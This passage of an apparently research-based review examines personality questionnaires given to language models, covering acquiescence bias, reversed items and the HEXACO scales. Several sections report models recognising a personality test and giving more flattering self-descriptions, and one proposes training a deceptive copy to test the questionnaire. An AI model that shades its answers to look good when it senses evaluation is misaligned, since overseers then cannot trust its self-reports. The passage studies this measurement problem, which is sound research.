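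The researchers also rewrote the questions to suit language models, removing references to feelings and bodies. For example, they changed "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, though such references may still be inappropriate for other reasons.

The paper suggests that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behavior. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, which consists of questionnaire answers. Shuffling the questions can show that a score depends on their order, but not how consistently the model would behave while writing code or advising a customer.

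Bodroža and colleagues had speculated that models with fewer parameters might be more stable. PERSIST found the opposite across a much wider range of sizes. Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* describes a study led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind. Of the 18 models tested, the larger ones trained to follow instructions emulated human traits most accurately.

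### Models from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have given the HEXACO questionnaire to newer models, but detailed scores are scarcer than for the GPT-4 generation. *The Illusion of Debiasing* gave it to DeepSeek-V3.2 mainly to study the effects of personas. Personality Bench covers 31 models and 13 tests, including HEXACO. EarthPilot collected 129,720 answers in 4,324 requests, an average of 30 items per request.

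EarthPilot's summary is not a reliable source for individual HEXACO scores. It puts Claude Fable 5 below the average of the tested models on Honesty-Humility, but also describes it as having the highest Honesty-Humility. At least one of these claims must be wrong, unless they refer to different comparison groups.

The summary shows how much scores can change between versions. Agreeableness in the Claude Opus series fell from 5.00, the maximum, to 4.42 over six releases, and was 4.64 in Claude Fable 5. These figures come from five samples per model. On a separate test, narcissism fell from 4.29 in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.00 in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a larger difference than any EarthPilot found between companies. A result for "Gemini" or "Claude" should therefore specify the version, and a score from 2024 is a poor guide to a model released under the same name in 2026.

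Agreeableness scores above 4 are consistent with what Bodroža and colleagues found in most of the older models. Earlier answers affected later ones in GPT-3 and again in the much newer models in PERSIST. Nobody seems to have repeated Miotto and colleagues' temperature experiment with HEXACO on a current model. The drift should still occur wherever a model has more than one plausible answer, because it follows from how temperature works, but its size and direction could differ.

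Bodroža and colleagues collected all their data in 2024 or earlier, so their findings that GPT-4 and Gemini gave unstable answers, and that Big Five answers were more stable than HEXACO answers, may be out of date. PERSIST tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, among other models, but not the 2026 models that always reason before answering.

A new HEXACO retest would be inexpensive. EarthPilot spent $89.67 on all its answers, or about seven cents per hundred. At that rate, giving the 100-item form 30 times to each of ten current models would cost about $21. Starting a fresh conversation for every item would cost somewhat more.

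## Answering by direction and not by content: what reversed items reveal

Suppose a program answers "4" ("agree") to all 60 HEXACO items without reading them. Its answers stay the same however the items are shuffled or reworded. Recoding turns each 4 on a reversed item into a 2, so the program scores (4 × 4 + 6 × 2) / 10, or 2.8, on Honesty-Humility and Conscientiousness, where six of the ten items are reversed. It scores 3.2 on Emotionality, Extraversion and Agreeableness, and 3.0 on Openness.

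If these scores are split at the midpoint, the respondent is classed as emotional, outgoing and agreeable, but dishonest and careless. Openness falls exactly at the midpoint. A program that answers "2" to every item gets the opposite description of honest, diligent, introverted, quick-tempered and not very fearful.

The first program's Honesty-Humility score of 2.8 looks worse when compared with people's scores. In Ashton and Lee's Oregon sample, women averaged 3.98 with a standard deviation of 0.50, and men averaged 3.76 with a standard deviation of 0.55. If scores are normally distributed, the program scored lower than about 99% of the women and 96% of the men. A reader given only the six scores would miss the problem, which is obvious from the 60 answers.

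### Separating trait from bias

Meyer and colleagues treat every answer as the sum of four parts. On a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3, their equation is

answer = 3 + *k* × (trait − 3) + bias + noise

The keying, *k*, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias is the number of points by which a respondent leans toward the top of the scale whatever the item says, and it is negative for someone who leans toward the bottom. Noise is specific to each item and roughly cancels out over many items, which leaves these averages (before any recoding):

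forward mean = trait + bias

reversed mean = 6 − trait + bias

Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

trait = 3 + (forward mean − reversed mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reversed mean) / 2 − 3

In the worked scoring example, the invented respondent who scored 4.3 on Honesty-Humility gave the four forward-keyed items an average of 4.5 and the six reversed items an average of 1.83. The trait estimate is therefore 3 + 2.67 / 2, or 4.33, and the bias estimate is 6.33 / 2 − 3, or 0.17, so this respondent was answering almost entirely by content. The program that always answers "4" has a trait estimate of 3 and a bias estimate of 1.

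The same equation gives the effect of bias on a score. Recoding turns the reversed mean into trait − bias. If *p* is the share of reversed items, then

score = (1 − *p*)(trait + bias) + *p*(trait − bias) = trait + (1 − 2*p*) × bias

Reversing half the items cancels out the bias. If no items are reversed, the whole bias goes into the score and can't be separated from the trait using the answers alone. The program that always answers "4" scores 3 + (1 − 1.2) × 1 on Honesty-Humility, which is again 2.8.

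### What the differences between models consist of

If respondents differ mainly in a trait, those with a high forward mean will have a low reversed mean, so the two will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, both means will rise and fall together. With enough items to make the noise negligible, the correlation is

ρ = (bias variance − trait variance) / (bias variance + trait variance)

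and the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + ρ) / 2.

Meyer and colleagues applied this test to 56 models and 20,993 people who had answered the same Big Five questionnaire.

| Trait | Correlation among people | Correlation among models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 |

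For Neuroticism, bias accounts for 84% (1.68 / 2) of the variation between models and 9% of the variation between people. Across all five traits, its share ranges from 81% to 90% for models and from 9% to 16% for people.

Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items, like the imaginary program. They were mostly small, but one had 30 billion parameters. Without these five, the correlations range from +.55 to +.74, so bias still accounts for more than three-quarters of the variation.

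The human figures are probably similar for HEXACO. Kam, Schermer and colleagues (2013) analyzed answers to the 60-item form from 1,457 pairs of twins in *Heritability of Acquiescence Bias and Item Keying Response Style*. The six dimensions accounted for 33.18% of the variance and acquiescence for 2.11%, while most of the rest was unexplained. Acquiescence therefore made up about 6% of the variance that the dimensions and acquiescence explained together. The comparison is rough because the statistical model was different, but people evidently answer HEXACO items mainly by content.

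### Consistency that comes from bias

Meyer and colleagues also gave the models 24 measures of risk-taking that 1,507 people had completed in an earlier study. Some were questionnaires and others were tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries. In a lottery task, a problem works like a reversed item if the risky choice is option A instead of option B. A respondent who likes risk will switch from B to A on such a problem, unlike one who favors the letter B.

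Together with the five personality scales, this made 29 instruments, in which between none and half of the items were reversed. The more reversed items an instrument had, the less consistent the models looked. The share of reversed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reversed items, models' answers correlated at .61 on average and Cronbach's alpha reached .85 to .96, which psychologists normally consider good to excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was about zero, and alpha fell as low as −.52 on one of the tasks.

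Suppose models differ only in bias, and any two items with the same keying correlate at .61. After recoding, two items with opposite keying correlate at −.61. In a ten-item scale with six forward and four reversed items, 21 of the 45 pairs have the same keying and 24 have opposite keying. The average correlation is therefore .61 × (21 − 24) / 45, or −.04, which gives an alpha of −.64. If all ten items were forward-keyed, the same answers would give an alpha of .94.

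When a researcher gives HEXACO to many models, an alpha across the models that is close to zero or negative is a warning sign that they may differ mainly in their bias toward one end of the response scale. The ten-item scales can reveal this because they mix regular and reversed items.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports alphas of at least .93 for its five scales, although about half the items written for the questionnaire were reversed. These high alphas can't rule out bias, even though they seem to contradict the pattern. Each item was scored in the direction it loaded on its factor, which need not be the direction in which it was written. If bias made two opposite items rise and fall together, this method would count them as agreeing.

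### Checks on the result

Misread negations seem to explain little of the apparent bias. Reversed items often contain a "not", which language models sometimes misread, but when Meyer and colleagues kept only the reversed items without negations, the forward-reverse correlations changed by between −.03 and +.08.

The pattern also held across ten test setups, which varied the order of the answer options, whether earlier items were visible, and whether the test used the model's written answer or its probabilities. The correlation between reversed items and consistency stayed between −.83 and −.95.

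Larger models weren't clearly less biased. Among the 46 open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, size correlated with the amount of bias at −.14 to −.25, depending on the trait, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. But with only 46 models, a correlation has to reach about .29 to be significant, so bias may well decline modestly with size.

The ten proprietary models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, did better. Their forward and reversed means still correlated positively, but less strongly. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, about twice as large on Openness and Extraversion, and in between on Neuroticism.

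Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average of all the people, and even the proprietary models were consistently more biased than that average. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes noise. But averaging also cancels the biases of people who lean in opposite directions, so it makes people look less biased than they are. The median person is a fairer standard, and the proprietary models met it on two of five traits.

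Ten models are too few to generalize from, and the researchers present those results as purely descriptive. They tested these models in April and May 2026, so the results don't cover later models. The open-weight models had a median size of 7.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind popular chatbots.

### Which way models lean

Early results suggested ordinary acquiescence. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 50-item Big Five test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared their answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online. They measured "agree bias", the difference between the forward mean and the recoded reversed mean. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. Meyer and colleagues' equation halves this difference, which gives 0.30 and 0.75. The average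 person's agree bias was close to zero, though GPT-4's was within the human range, higher than 89% of people's.

Among the 56 newer models, some leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that the bias comes from sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear, which should push every model toward "agree". They found that each model's bias was fairly stable within a type of instrument, but they don't know what causes it.

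Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts and concluded that in English they are biased toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The counts don't really support this. When GPT-4o had to choose between two labels, it chose the first one 2,129 times out of 3,394. When asked whether the first label applied, it answered "yes" only 1,249 times, which does look like a pull toward "no". But when asked whether it *disagreed* that the first label applied, so that "no" meant the same as choosing that label, it answered "no" only 1,476 times, fewer than the 2,129 expected from its original choices.

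Braun compared the 1,476 with the 1,265 times GPT-4o had chosen the *second* label, which is the wrong baseline for this wording. Measured against the correct baseline, all five models moved away from the first label in both versions. The original question always listed that label first, so a preference for the first option might explain the shift. The experiment shows that the form of a question can greatly change a model's answer, but it doesn't establish a general preference for "no".

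### Same-direction answers that make sense

Some answers that look biased may be sensible. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, simulated people rated themselves on 342 pairs of opposite adjectives. The pair "ladylike" and "unladylike" was the second least consistent, because male characters rejected both words. A man can reasonably feel that neither word describes him, though the paper attributes the result to the model's rigid ideas about gender.

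Most of the pairs were more consistent, with 83% scoring at least .75 on an index where 1 means perfectly opposite ratings. But the index is lenient, because it deducts only .125 for each step of discrepancy. A character that rated every adjective one step above the middle would be two steps off on each pair and still score .75.

Similarly, a chatbot with no social life might truthfully disagree with both a forward-keyed item saying that the first thing it always does in a new place is make friends and a reversed item saying that it is unpopular. The equation would count both answers as evidence of a bias toward disagreement.

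Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that many items assume the respondent has a body or a will, and suggest that models might show stable profiles on tests designed for them. Inapplicable items could explain some of the disagreement in their results, but not why other models agree with both an item and its opposite, or why a model would prefer one letter in a choice between lotteries.

### What near-balanced keying rescues

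Nobody seems to have repeated the 56-model test with HEXACO. But the equation shows how much a given bias would distort a HEXACO score, because Ashton and Lee gave every ten-item scale between four and six reversed items. The table uses the two sizes of bias that Sühr and colleagues found.

| Scale on the 60-item form | Share reversed | Error with a bias of 0.30 | Error with a bias of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
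| Honesty-Humility, Conscientiousness | .6 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Emotionality, Extraversion, Agreeableness | .4 | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| Openness | .5 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgivingness and sociability facets | 0 | +0.30 | +0.75 |
| Modesty and prudence facets | 1 | −0.30 | −0.75 |

Near-balanced keying removes at least 80% of the bias from the six dimension scores. The largest remaining error in the table is 0.15 points, about a quarter of a human standard deviation. That could change a label near the midpoint, but it couldn't make a very honest respondent look dishonest. But some facets get no protection, so a model with a bias of 0.75 could look 1.5 points more forgiving than modest without having either trait.

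The figure of 81–90% describes how models' raw answers differ before scoring. If HEXACO answers contained the same mixture of trait and bias, near-balanced keying would reduce the bias variance in the scores to (0.2)², or 4%, of its original size on five dimensions. Bias would then account for about 15–26% of the combined trait and bias variation in those scores, and for none of it on Openness. Meyer and colleagues' conclusion that psychological profiles are "artifacts of the instrument" is therefore much stronger for questionnaires with few reversed items than for HEXACO dimension scores.

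Removing the bias may leave only weak correlations between items. If the average correlation were .05, a ten-item scale would have an alpha of only .34, and a different set of ten items could easily rank the models differently. The models might still differ in ways that don't add up to traits. A model can respond distinctively to many individual words or items without being generally more honest or more anxious than other models. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) examined models' ratings of words on 14 qualities, such as how moral or exciting a word seems. They separated out the models' shared judgments and each model's directional bias, and found that model-specific reactions to particular words made up 4.8–34.0% of the variance.

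### Problems that reversed items can't fix

Refusals can change the balance between forward-keyed and reversed items in a scale. If a model declines to answer two of the four forward-keyed Honesty-Humility items, three-quarters of the remaining items are reversed, and the error grows from −0.2 to −0.5 times the bias.

Reversed items also don't correct a tendency to answer near the middle of the scale. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires as real Lithuanian employees, using each employee's profile. The standard deviation of the answers within one questionnaire was 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for the people. The same shrinkage would turn a HEXACO score of 4.2 into 3.8. Recoding can't undo this, because answers to regular and reversed items both move toward 3.

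Bias is easy to underestimate in models with very high or very low scores, because answers can't go past the ends of the scale. Suppose a model has a trait level of 4.8 and a bias of 0.5. Adding them gives a forward mean of 5.3, but the highest possible answer is 5. With a forward mean of 5 and a reversed mean of 1.7, the estimated bias is only 0.35 and the estimated trait level is 4.65.

Even equal numbers of forward and reversed items protect only the total score from acquiescence. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* used scales balanced in this way, and its statistical model still needed a separate variable for acquiescence to describe the individual answers well. A researcher who analyzes correlations between HEXACO items has the same problem, because the bias is still in each answer.

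The easiest precaution is to publish the forward and reversed means separately, so that readers can calculate the bias themselves. One dimension isn't enough for a good estimate. If the noise in a single answer has a standard deviation of 1 point, a bias estimate from ten items will typically be off by about 0.32 points. Averaging the estimates from all six dimensions reduces that to about 0.13, assuming the model's bias is the same in each.

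Researchers can also change the response scale. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* varied the number that stood for each answer from run to run, so that "5" might mean strong agreement in one run and something else in the next. Over many runs, this should cancel out a preference for a particular number, but not a preference for the word "agree". Meyer and colleagues reversed the scale for every item, which didn't remove the bias in their experiments. They suggest reversing it for half of the items within a questionnaire, but they haven't tested this.

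### The level that models have in common

The bias share measures only how models differ from each other, so it can be large even when they all respond to the content of the items. Suppose that every model in a group had an Agreeableness trait close to 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.13, while their biases had a standard deviation of 0.40. Bias would account for 90% of the variation between them, yet all of them would be describing themselves as agreeable.

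Models' scores may mostly reflect what the models have in common. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models and found that differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores. In Meyer and colleagues' panel, most trait estimates were close to the midpoint. But that panel consisted mainly of small models, and some larger ones have produced HEXACO scores that bias alone can't explain.

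A respondent who gives the same answer to every item on the 60-item form will score between 2.6 and 3.4 on every dimension. GPT-3's scores of 3.10 for Emotionality and Agreeableness at a temperature of 0 are inside that range, so they can't show on their own that it was responding to the content. GPT-4's average of 4.63 for Honesty-Humility, in *Cognitive phantoms*, is far outside it. Even if GPT-4 strongly agreed with all four forward-keyed items, its average answer to the six reversed items must have been about 1.6 or lower. It was therefore rejecting admissions of greed and dishonesty while agreeing with statements about fairness and sincerity. An honest respondent would answer this way, but so would one that had learned which answers make a good impression.

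## Answering to look good, and recognising the test

Reversed items can't detect a respondent who reads each statement carefully and picks the answer that makes the best impression. Psychologists call answering this way socially desirable responding.

Two sincerity items on the 60-item form show the problem. Item 54 is about not pretending to like someone to get favors. Item 30, which is reverse-keyed, is about laughing at a person's worst jokes to get something from them. The respondents in the table are invented.

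| Respondent | Item 54 | Item 30R | After recoding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, answers candidly | 5 | 1 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| Manipulative, answers candidly | 2 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| Manipulative, wants to look good | 5 | 1 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 4 and 2 | 3 |

The first and third respondents give identical answers, so no scoring rule can distinguish them. For a sincere respondent, the candid answer is also the flattering one.

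The equation for separating trait from directional bias doesn't correct for a wish to look good either. Suppose this wish moves every answer *s* points toward the more desirable end. On Honesty-Humility, the forward mean becomes trait + *s* and the reversed mean becomes 6 − trait − *s*. The equation then estimates the trait as trait + *s* and the bias as zero. If respondents differ in how much they flatter themselves, Cronbach's alpha may even rise, because flattery moves all the items on a scale together.

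### Longer batches, better scores

The best-known experiment on this problem used models from 2023 and 2024. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. If a model were simply describing itself, the batch size shouldn't matter. But GPT-4's scores on all five traits became more flattering when it saw 20 items at a time instead of one:

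| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time | Shift in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile. The other models moved in the same direction. Between batches of one and batches of ten, the shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

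Salecha and colleagues think the models recognised that they were taking a personality test. After seeing five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. When the prompt contained only one item, telling GPT-4 outright that it was taking a Big Five test had about the same effect as showing it five items. This is the strongest part of their case, because a longer batch also puts the model's earlier answers in the prompt, which might change its scores for other reasons. Recognition can't be the whole explanation, though, since Claude 3 Opus shifted much less than GPT-4.

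The shift survived paraphrased items, three ways of ordering them and temperatures from 0 to 1.2, and shrank only when items were reversed. When the researchers used negations to make every item reverse-keyed, GPT-4's average shift fell to 0.38 points, from 0.81 on the original questionnaire. With every item forward-keyed, it was 0.76. A growing tendency to agree can't explain all three results by itself, because the original questionnaire mixes the two kinds of item and should then have produced a shift between 0.38 and 0.76. Perhaps the added negations made it harder for GPT-4 to tell which answer looked good.

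The one-at-a-time scores may not be GPT-4's candid answers. All five are fairly close to 3, which is what we would expect if GPT-4 often chose "neutral" for an isolated statement about a person. Recognizing the test might have led it to stop choosing "neutral" rather than to abandon an accurate self-description. The experiment shows that the scores depend on context and move in a flattering direction, but it can't show which score, if either, is correct.

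In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, called the effect size "insane" and said it never occurs in humans. People change their answers a great deal when asked to fake them, but probably not this much just because a form is longer.

### Faking on request

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, borrowed that method from human research. They gave nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the same Big Five items under two conditions. In one, they told the model to answer honestly, and in the other, they told it to present itself "in the best possible light". In both, the model played one of 50 invented people, each with a known personality profile.

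For each model and trait, the effect size was

*d*ᶻ = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts across the 50 characters

With ordinary ratings, all nine models' scores shifted in the flattering direction on all five traits. Most models had an average effect above 0.5, which Okada and colleagues treat as large enough to make a questionnaire unsuitable. They describe the effects as comparable to those in people told to fake their answers.

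These effect sizes can't be compared with Salecha and colleagues' 1.20, because the denominators differ. If every character's score rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points, *d*ᶻ would be very large, even though a rise of 0.3 points is only about half a human standard deviation.

Okada and colleagues asked models to make a good impression, so their experiment measured how easily a model can fake the questionnaire. A model that follows instructions well should give more flattering answers when asked. Salecha and colleagues never asked for a good impression, so their results are better evidence of what models do by default.

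### Choosing between equally good statements

Okada and colleagues also tested a forced-choice format as a remedy. The respondent sees two statements and indicates which is the better description and by how much, rather than rating each statement separately. The statements in each pair measure different traits but are about equally desirable, so neither choice looks better. For example, one pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and another is "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself".

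GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9 so that statements with similar ratings could be paired. On a separate list of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at .95 with human ratings. An optimization program then chose 30 pairs of statements whose desirability ratings differed by 0.03 points on average and 0.18 at most.

Forced-choice answers need a different scoring method. If a researcher counted how often each respondent chose the statements for each trait, everyone's trait scores would add up to the same total, so a high score on one trait would require a low score on another. Okada and colleagues instead used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate an unobserved trait from the probability of each answer. Their model assumes that a statement's appeal depends on the respondent's trait level, and that the answer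 depends on the difference in appeal between the statements.

The format greatly reduced faking. Every model's average effect fell, typically to 0.5 or below, and many effects on individual traits were close to zero. A few models still shifted noticeably.

However, the forced-choice format gave a less accurate picture of the characters. When the researchers correlated the estimated trait scores with the profiles they had assigned, ratings often gave higher correlations, though most forced-choice correlations were at least .50. A correlation of .50 means that the scores account for only a quarter of the variation in the intended profiles, compared with about half for a correlation of .70. Forced choice may have been less accurate partly because it produced 30 answers instead of 60.

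The pairs have a further limitation that matters for safety research. If low Neuroticism counts as desirable, each of the 30 pairs contains either two favorable statements or two unfavorable ones. A person who is both respectful and calm would answer "about the same" to the first example, and so would a person who is neither. The scoring model can recover some of the difference when one statement is more closely tied to its trait than the other. But the format is much better at ranking a respondent's traits than at showing whether they are all strong, so it suppresses an improvement across all traits, whether fake or real.

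In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues had already compared forced choice with ratings in six models. According to Okada and colleagues, Li's team found that forced choice was less sensitive to temperature and better at distinguishing models. Neither result shows that the answers are candid. Okada and colleagues' inventory has no Honesty-Humility scale, so a HEXACO version would need new pairs. For example, an item about refusing bribes would have to be paired with an equally admirable one, such as always trying to be accurate.

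### A public form with a public key

Respondents can tell what the HEXACO items are about the first time they read them. Anyone knows, for example, which answer to a question about bribes looks better. Psychologists call such items transparent. Transparency makes faking easy, but a transparent questionnaire can still be useful for people, since Honesty-Humility scores predicted cheating in the die-roll studies.

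The items are also easy to find. Ashton and Lee printed all 60 in their 2009 article, with the key on the same page. They also offer the 60-item and 100-item forms and their keys as free downloads for nonprofit research. They ask researchers to keep online surveys behind a password or out of search engines, but the published copies remain available. AI research adds more copies. For example, Liu and colleagues reprinted Honesty-Humility items from the 100-item form and marked the reversed ones. Language models' training data therefore probably includes the questionnaire.

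Nobody seems to have tested whether models have memorized the HEXACO questionnaire. The closest evidence is *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025), which tested 21 models on four other questionnaires, covering the Big Five, values, moral foundations and dark traits.

In one task, researchers gave a model the name of a questionnaire and an item number and asked for the wording. They then scored how close the answer was in meaning to the real item, up to a maximum of 1. The average was 0.31, about the same as the 0.32 that a general description of the trait would have scored, so most models showed little sign of recalling particular items. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 0.56 overall and 0.67 on the Big Five questionnaire. It also filled in 84% of the missing keywords in the Big Five items, compared with an average of 34% for all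 the models.

Models did much better on the other tasks, but these are weaker evidence of memorization. The prompts included the item and the trait names, so a careful reader who had never seen the questionnaire could also do well. Models matched items to traits almost perfectly, averaging 0.94 out of 1. When Han and colleagues asked for the answer that would produce a particular score, the models missed by an average of 0.45 points, compared with 1.73 or more for random guessing. GPT-5 made no errors on the Big Five items.

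Whether a model remembers the key or works it out makes little difference to faking, because either way it can produce whatever score the situation seems to call for. This is probably why paraphrasing didn't help Salecha and colleagues, since the new wording was still obviously part of a personality test. Memorization matters more when a researcher wants to know whether a model's answers are its own or a reproduction of published results. Han and colleagues' experiments cost about $50 in total, so repeating them with HEXACO would be cheap.

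### Disguising the question

Social scientists often hide what they want to know so that people are less likely to answer in ways that make themselves look good. They describe an invented person or situation, vary several details at once and ask for a judgment. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* to compare social bias in people and 11 models.

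In one experiment, respondents acted as landlords and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to invite an applicant to view a property. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who weren't trans. The six models trained to follow instructions rated trans women the same or up to 0.15 points higher. But on a separate question-answering test, all six leaned toward stereotypes about gender identity when the question didn't contain enough information to answer it.

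Weeber and colleagues suspect that explicit words such as "trans" trigger favorable responses that models learned in the later stages of training. The favorable judgments were particularly strong in instruction-tuned models, which supports this explanation, but the researchers didn't train any models to test it. Their results concern social bias, not personality, but still give a reason to doubt that a disguise that works on people will work on models.

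Other indirect methods may do better. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes research in which models avoided claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, in direct self-reports but revealed them in responses to more natural prompts.

### What if the flattering answer is true?

Developers try to make chatbots honest, patient and careful. If they succeed, a model should score high on Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, and a researcher would be wrong to dismiss those scores as flattery. Researchers disagree about a similar question in humans. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) cites a paper whose title describes impression management "as an expression of honesty-humility", which would mean that some people who claim to be unusually virtuous are telling the truth.

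Extremely high scores still deserve suspicion. Only 0.7% of adults in Ashton and Lee's Oregon sample got the maximum Honesty-Humility score of 5.0. GPT-3 seems to have scored 5.0 in one of its two sessions, on a longer form where a perfect score should be even harder to get.

The simplest test would be to repeat Salecha and colleagues' experiment with HEXACO. A model that accurately reports its honesty should get about the same score whether it sees one item or 60, and whether or not the researcher calls it a personality test. If the score rises from 3.6 to 4.5, at least one of those scores is wrong. A constant score would be harder to interpret, because a single item about bribery may already be enough to elicit the flattering answer. Comparing honest and fake-good instructions has the same weakness, since a model that scores 4.8 under both could be honest or could be answering to look good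 both times.

Researchers could also check which scores are high. Training a model to be honest has no obvious connection to making it more outgoing, whereas answering to look good should improve its scores on every trait that people admire. GPT-4's scores improved on all five traits, including Extraversion, so honesty training alone explains the shift poorly.

Some HEXACO items allow a more specific test, because the flattering answer can't be literally true of a chatbot with no memory of past conversations. Item 37 is about often being told that one has a good imagination, and item 15 is about sometimes being told that one is too stubborn. A model that takes them literally should disagree with both, and one imitating a typical person might agree with both. A model that agrees with the compliment but not the criticism is answering as someone trying to look good would. An imaginative, easygoing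 person could also answer that way, so the test would need many such pairs.

Stronger evidence would come from changing the trait. A researcher could train one copy of a model to deceive users for gain, leave another copy alone and give both the questionnaire. If the deceptive copy still scored 4.6 on Honesty-Humility, the score would be useless for detecting that kind of deception. If its score fell sharply, the questionnaire would at least be picking up something that changed with the model's conduct. The researcher would still have to check that the training hadn't simply taught the copy to describe itself as dishonest.

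## Whether models' answers form the six dimensions

Averaging ten Honesty-Humility answers is useful in people because the answers are correlated. People who would refuse a bribe also tend to care less about luxury, and psychologists think that a lasting tendency in the person explains both. If the answers were unrelated, their average wouldn't measure anything, just as the average of a person's shoe size, number of cousins and monthly phone bill doesn't.

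Correlation between the answers is also not enough to show that they measure honesty, because a tendency to agree with statements or to choose answers that look good can make them correlate too.

### Two conditions for validity

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies to language models a strict definition of validity that Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004. A test measures an attribute only if:

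1. the attribute exists in the respondent, and
2. differences in the attribute cause differences in the score.

A bathroom scale meets both conditions because people have weight and a heavier person compresses the spring further. An Honesty-Humility score would meet them if models had some lasting tendency toward honesty and differences in that tendency caused differences in their answers.

Factor analysis can't prove either condition, because different causes can produce the same correlations, but it can provide evidence against them. If differences in six traits cause the answers, the items should sort into six groups in any population whose members differ in those traits.

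### What counts as a respondent

A respondent in a human study is one person, but researchers studying language models have used three different populations of respondents. Lin warns that statistical methods designed for people don't automatically apply to language models.

| Respondents | What differs between them | What a factor would describe |
|---|---|---|
| People | Their lives and dispositions | How traits vary together in people |
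| Repeated runs of one model | Random sampling, temperature, earlier answers | How one model's answers fluctuate |
| Characters played by one model | The descriptions in the prompt | Which traits the model puts together in a character |
| Different models | Training and design | How models differ from each other |

The choice can decide the result. If two items reflect a trait equally well and their noise is independent, the correlation between them is

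trait variance / (trait variance + noise variance)

Suppose a model has an Honesty-Humility level of 4.5 in every run, and its answers vary around that level with a standard deviation of 0.5. Across runs, the trait variance is 0, so the items don't correlate and Cronbach's alpha is 0. If the same model instead plays 300 characters whose honesty levels have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between items is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or .80, and alpha for ten items is .98. The same questionnaire therefore looks unreliable in the first analysis and highly reliable in the second, but neither alpha measures how honest the model is.

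Treating each run of a model as a separate person also exaggerates the sample size. A thousand runs of one model give a precise estimate of how that model answers one prompt, but they are evidence about only one model.

### Four hundred runs of the same model

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg treated each run of a model as a respondent. They gave the 60-item HEXACO form to 365 people from a representative British sample and ran it about 400 times on each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The people and the models also answered a 42-item questionnaire about dark traits, with items such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt".

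GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run. An item that never varies can't correlate with anything, so the researchers had to leave this model out of the factor analysis. They also couldn't run the analysis on the other two models' answers to the dark-traits items, because those answers failed a standard check of whether a factor analysis is justified.

Confirmatory factor analysis tests whether answers fit a structure that the researcher specifies in advance. For the HEXACO items, the six-factor structure fitted the human respondents' answers only moderately, with a comparative fit index of .75, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least .90. The analysis of GPT-3.5's answers produced correlations greater than 1 between factors, which are impossible, and the analysis of GPT-4's answers never reached a solution.

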